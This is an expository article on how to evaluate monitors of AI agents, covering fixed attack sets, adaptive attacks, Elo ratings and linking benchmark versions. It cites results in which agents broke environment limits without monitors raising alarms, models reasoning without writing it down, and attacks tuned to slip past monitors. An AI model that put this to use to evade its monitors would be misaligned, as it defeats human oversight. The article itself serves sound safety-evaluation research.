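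In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that make agents possible to monitor in AISI's testing of new models. They found many of these properties weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out in the least protected of several simulated environments, with a monitor that saw only actions, broke the environment's limits without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models.

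The 45% is the share of attempts that both succeeded and went unflagged, so it is not a miss rate. A more capable agent succeeds more often, so the figure could rise even if the monitor caught the same share of successful attempts. It also leaves out refusals, which made up 64% of Mythos 5.2's runs, so unflagged successes were about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. A newer model that AISI did not identify reached 32%, and the monitor caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complicated actions.

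Written reasoning may also become less useful to monitors. METR found that access to GPT-5's reasoning raised monitors' catch rates by more than 50 percentage points, though the effect for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much smaller. But GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing down any working, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes in AISI's tests. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) reports OpenAI experiments on how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how well they control what they write in their reasoning. Both are imperfect measures of how easily a monitor can follow a model, but they led OpenAI to expect that reasoning will become harder to monitor as models improve. If so, old transcripts with full, candid reasoning would overstate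 how well a monitor will do on newer agents.

*Evaluating red team and blue team capability for AI control* proposes rating agents and monitors together with Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. On the usual Elo scale,

chance that the monitor wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((agent's rating − monitor's rating) ÷ 400))

If a monitor and an agent start with equal ratings and both gain 200 points, the monitor's chance of beating the new agent is still 50%, but its chance of beating the old one rises to 76%. A fixed attack set shows only the second figure. The researchers applied the method to LinuxArena to see whether monitors are improving faster than attackers. They have only low to medium confidence in the first results because they tested few models and probably did not get the best performance from them.

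## What a score on a fixed attack set supports

If a new monitor catches 85% of an old attack set at a 1% false-positive rate, its developer will want to infer how well it would catch attacks nobody has made yet. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines this kind of inference in tests of chatbots. It argues that a success rate describes only the attempts in one test, so any claim that one system is safer than another needs further support. For a monitor, the claims might be as follows.

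| Claim | What it needs besides the score |
|---|---|
| The monitor catches 85% of these transcripts | Correct labels |
| It would catch about 85% of further attacks made in the same way | Enough independent attacks |
| It would catch about 85% of attacks developed against it | Evidence that such attacks would do no better than the old ones |
| It would catch about 85% of harmful behaviour by agents at work | An argument that the test attacks are a good guide to that behaviour |

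A developer can use a monitor's score on these transcripts to estimate its score on further attacks made in the same way, and a larger sample makes the estimate more precise. But the developer can't use it to estimate the score on attacks made in another way, however large the sample, because the sample contains none of them.

### Misses and catches

A single missed attack proves that a monitor has a weakness, no matter who made the attack or which monitor they made it for. Chouldechova and colleagues describe this kind of testing as an existence proof and distinguish it from measurement. A catch proves much less, because someone developing attacks against the monitor would drop the one that failed and try another.

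Even a miss shows only that the monitor has a weakness, which may not matter in practice. Griffin and colleagues saw a monitor excuse harmful behaviour because of oddities introduced by the way they had produced the transcripts. Whether such a miss matters depends on whether real agents would behave in the same odd way. A miss that scored just below the threshold may also disappear when the monitor reads the transcript again.

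A monitor can flag an attack too late to stop it. Pramod and colleagues gave a monitor credit only if its first flag came after the agent first committed to something harmful and before it carried out the harm. The median length of this window was two messages for prompt injection and ten for their other kind of attack, in which the harm builds up over several requests. Every monitor they tested was poor at flagging this second kind within the window, including some that separated harmful from harmless runs well. This is a problem mainly when the monitor is supposed to stop the agent, rather than when people review the transcripts afterwards.

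### Why old attacks are a minimum test

Anyone developing attacks against a new monitor can start by trying the old ones, so they could achieve a miss rate at least as high as the new monitor's miss rate on the old set. The result on the old set doesn't put an upper limit on the miss rate they could achieve.

Suppose a new monitor misses 5% of untuned attacks and 15% of old attacks tuned on other monitors. Attacks tuned on the new monitor itself might raise its miss rate from 5% to 25%, or to 65%. The monitor's score on the old attacks is the same in both cases, so the developer can't tell which case holds without developing attacks against the new monitor.

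A developer can't use transfer figures from other experiments to work out how much worse a new monitor would do against attacks tuned on it. Those figures compare the held-out monitor with the development monitor, and in the tests of agent monitors they ranged from about 0.01 to 1.4, depending on the environment and the method. Griffin and colleagues never tuned attacks on GPT-5.4 and note that doing so could produce stronger ones, so the highest miss rate they found, 23%, is not an upper limit.

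High transfer makes old attacks worth keeping. Because some of the advantage from tuning carries over to later monitors, a new monitor that does badly on the old set has a known problem. If none carried over, an old tuned set would be no harder for later monitors than an untuned one, and a pass would mean very little. Software engineers use regression tests in the same way. They rerun tests for old bugs before each release, but they don't take a pass as proof that the program has no new bugs.

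Almost no researchers defending image classifiers against altered images in 2017 tested new defences against attacks designed for them, but by 2020 nearly all did. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) still substantially reduced the reported accuracy of all 13 defences it examined, which had been published at leading conferences. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness in 12 defences for language models, most of which were originally reported to stop almost all attacks.

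The image researchers assumed that the attacker knew everything about the defence. A deployed agent usually can't practise against its monitor, so its attacks may be much easier to catch than attacks tuned on that monitor. Adaptive attacks show how badly a monitor could do, but it may do much better in practice.

### The argument from test attacks to real agents

According to Griffin and colleagues, a developer ultimately wants to know how likely the monitor would be to miss the transcript containing a particular agent's first dangerous action if that agent were deployed. Nobody has examples of that action before deployment, so developers have to use test attacks instead. These may be poor substitutes because the agent would not behave that way under its normal instructions, the test environment differs from real work, or real harm may not resemble any side task the researchers thought of.

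Griffin and colleagues therefore ask for a "legitimacy argument", an explicit case for why results on the test attacks are informative about deployment. A developer who believes that the true miss rate is closer to 0.5% than to 23% has to explain why the attacks that gave the lower figure are the better guide. If all the measured rates are low, the developer has to explain why more effort or another method would not have raised them. This is hard to do, because the researchers' own tuning had little success for several weeks before they found three different ways past the monitor.

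The usual argument is that the test is deliberately pessimistic, so a monitor that copes with attacks harsher than anything likely in practice should also cope with real agents. Griffin and colleagues argue that people can dismiss a high miss rate on a very harsh test as unrealistic, but that it is difficult to show that a milder test is pessimistic at all.

The first half of this dilemma arises only when the monitor fails. Passing a very harsh test would be real evidence in its favour, and a developer could make a failure harder to dismiss by deciding in advance what miss rate would rule out deployment. The second half is more serious, because a test can be harsh in every way its designers thought of and still leave out something important. Anthropic found that some of its newer monitors would have missed a real incident because of a feature of the model's reasoning. As far as Griffin and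 colleagues know, no published test had produced that feature. Pramod and colleagues expect results on their own fixed set of about 6,200 transcripts to overestimate safety, because any list of harms is incomplete and real adversaries can be more inventive.

### The case for fixed sets

When a test develops new attacks for each monitor, a miss rate of 2% may mean that the monitor is strong or that the attackers did a poor job. During the weeks when Griffin and colleagues were making little progress, their results would have looked the same in either case. On a fixed set, every monitor faces the same attacks, so a difference in catch rates at the same false-positive rate can't come from one team having tried harder than another.

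Laboratories that run their own attacks may also count success differently. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a published comparison of two attacks on a chatbot, with success rates of 89% and 31%. For the first attack, the researchers collected 392 answers to each request and judged the most promising one. For the second, they judged a single answer. An attack with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would succeed at least once in 392 independent attempts 98% of the time, so the two rates measure different things. Similarly, a monitor that misses 2% of individual attempts would appear to miss 64% if a laboratory made 50 independent attempts at each side task and counted the task as missed whenever at least one attempt got through.

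Fixed sets also take little work to reuse. Researchers run the agents and check the harm only once, then test each new monitor on the same transcripts. Other laboratories can repeat the test and should get nearly the same result.

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, showed that an attack set built on a few models can remain hard for other models. They developed attacks on four small open chat models and kept 500 that worked on as many of the four as possible. Across ten held-out models, these attacks succeeded 81.8% of the time on average, versus 53.1% for a random selection from the same pool. This is evidence about chat models, not monitors, and Zhang and colleagues say their benchmark does not replace attempts to break a particular model.

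### Two monitors and two sets of attacks

A developer can find out how much of a new monitor's improvement is specific to the old attacks by running the old and new monitors on both the old attack set and a fresh one. The catch rates below are invented. The example assumes that both monitors have the same false-positive rate on harmless examples matched to each set, and that the fresh attacks were made without feedback from either monitor.

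| | Old attacks | Fresh attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Old monitor | 60% | 45% |
| New monitor | 85% | 62% |
| New monitor's lead | 25 points | 17 points |

The new monitor is better on both sets, but its lead shrinks from 25 points on the old attacks to 17 on the fresh ones, so 8 points of the lead are specific to the old attacks. The old monitor's catch rate fell by 15 points on the fresh attacks, which suggests that much of the new monitor's 23-point drop came from those attacks being harder. Without the old monitor's scores, a developer might blame the whole drop on overfitting to the old set.

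The lead falls from 0.78 to 0.43 when measured in d′, so about 45% of the improvement is specific to the old attacks, compared with 32% when measured in percentage points. The two measures differ because moving from 60% to 85% takes a larger shift in scores than a 25-point gain in the middle of the scale. An experimenter should choose the measure before seeing the results.

The test also needs many attacks. If each set has 500 independent attacks and the two monitors' misses have a correlation of 0.3, the 8-point difference has a standard error of about 3.5 points. With 100 attacks in each set, the standard error is almost 8 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

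A real difference would still have two possible explanations. The new monitor may have done unusually well on the old attacks, for example because its developer trained it on them. Or the old monitor may have done unusually badly because someone used its feedback to build the set. In that case, the old set would exaggerate the new monitor's lead even if the new monitor had never seen it. Testing a third monitor that is as old as the first but was not used to build the set would help separate these explanations. If the third monitor's catch rate also fell by about 15 points, using the old monitor to build the set probably made little difference.

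A lead on a fixed test set doesn't always shrink on fresh examples. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test, newer classifiers' leads over older ones grew slightly. This is only weak evidence about sets of tuned attacks.

### Fresh attacks and held-out families

An ageing attack set can be replaced with new attacks made by the same procedure. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt their benchmark without any of the original prompts, 41 of the 45 pairs among the ten held-out models stayed in the same order (a rank correlation, Kendall's tau, of 0.82). A new set can therefore give a similar ranking while removing any advantage from having memorised the old one.

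Refreshing a set of agent attacks takes a lot of work, partly because someone has to confirm that each new attack does harm. Researchers often leave this check to a language model, whose errors can distort comparisons. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and an automated judge is right 80% of the time on each. The judge could still report 46% for one and 60% for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each. Harmless runs mislabelled as attacks would also lower every good monitor's score on the fresh set.

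If the original researchers never considered some kind of harm, fresh attacks made with the same procedure will probably leave it out too. Changing the procedure could fix that, but then the old and fresh sets would differ in how they were made as well as in age.

Leaving out a whole model family while developing the attacks addresses a different problem, which is that a monitor may be at a disadvantage if related models gave feedback. Zhang and colleagues found little sign of this. They rebuilt their set without the Llama models and then without the Gemma models, and success rates on four held-out models from those families changed by at most 1.6 points. However, the rates on three of the four were about 90% or higher, so they had little room to rise. The filtering experiments by Phang and colleagues are a better guide to sets built by selecting for failures. In those experiments, relatives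 of the filtering model usually fell in the ranking.

Only a few companies make the strongest monitors, so leaving out one company's models when building the attack set may remove some of the best feedback and produce easier attacks. Leaving them out also protects only that company. To protect every company, a benchmark builder would have to test each one on a set made without its models, so the monitors would no longer face the same attacks. Even then, models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, so the excluded models are not fully independent of those used to make the attacks.

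### Private items

Keeping some attacks private limits monitors' exposure to them in training, but outsiders can't check the labels or repeat the test. Whoever holds the attacks also has to run the monitors, and if a monitor runs on its developer's servers, testing it means sending the private transcripts there. The developer would have to promise not to keep them.

Keeping an attack set private doesn't make its attacks any newer. A monitor can score well on private attacks it has never seen and still do badly against attacks developed to target it.

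### Linking old and new sets

When a benchmark changes, scores on the two versions are comparable only if something connects them. Exam designers connect versions with anchors, which are questions that appear on both or people who take both. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out that anchoring is much easier with language models than with people, because every model can answer every question. A developer can run several old monitors on a new attack set, as in the two-by-two design. If a company has withdrawn the old monitors, the new set has to include some of the old attacks instead.

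Suppose last year's monitor caught 70% of the attacks in last year's set, and this year's monitor caught 70% of those in this year's set. The two sets share 200 attacks, of which last year's monitor caught 55% and this year's caught 70%. This year's monitor is better, but the overall scores are equal because this year's set is harder.

This works only if the shared attacks are a fair test of both monitors. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) explains that individual anchors can become easier or harder as long as the anchor set as a whole stays stable. Training on public attacks could break even this weaker condition by making all the shared attacks easier for the new monitor. The linked scores would then overstate its progress. Keeping the shared attacks private reduces this risk but has the drawbacks described above.

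Linking versions of a benchmark also adds uncertainty. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) used seven AI systems to connect two versions of METR's time-horizon measurements. Each doubling on the older version corresponded to a 2.3-fold increase on the newer one, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.6. The uncertainty grows with the size of the increase. If the same relationship held over five doublings, a 32-fold increase on the older version could correspond to a 34-fold to 124-fold increase on the newer one. The paper recommends choosing anchors from across the range of scores and from several model families. For monitors, that means keeping weak and strong monitors from several companies available for years, which could be expensive.

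### Elo ratings

Separate Elo ratings for attackers and monitors would avoid relying on one set of attacks, because each new attacker or monitor would be tested against several existing opponents. This would require continual testing, with enough matches for each new entrant at the same false-positive rate. Some old opponents would also have to stay available to keep ratings comparable over time.

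A single rating also assumes that a stronger monitor is stronger against every opponent. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time and B beats C 52% of the time, but A beats C 90% of the time. On the Elo scale, the first two results imply that A beats C only 57% of the time.

This assumption can fail when monitors have different weaknesses. Suppose one monitor catches 90% of attacker X's attempts and 50% of attacker Y's, while another catches 50% of X's and 90% of Y's. The monitors would get equal ratings, and Elo would predict a 70% catch rate in all four pairings, which is off by 20 percentage points in each. A developer who expected attacks like X's would have good reason to prefer the first monitor, but the ratings would not show it.

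Near-copies of an attacker also distort the ratings. Adding nine attackers almost identical to X to the pool would raise the first monitor's average catch rate to 86% and lower the second's to 54%. A benchmark builder can reduce this effect by giving groups of similar attackers less weight, but has to decide what counts as similar. The ratings also cover only attackers in the pool. If none of them developed attacks against the newest monitor, its rating could be much too high, as could its score on a fixed set.
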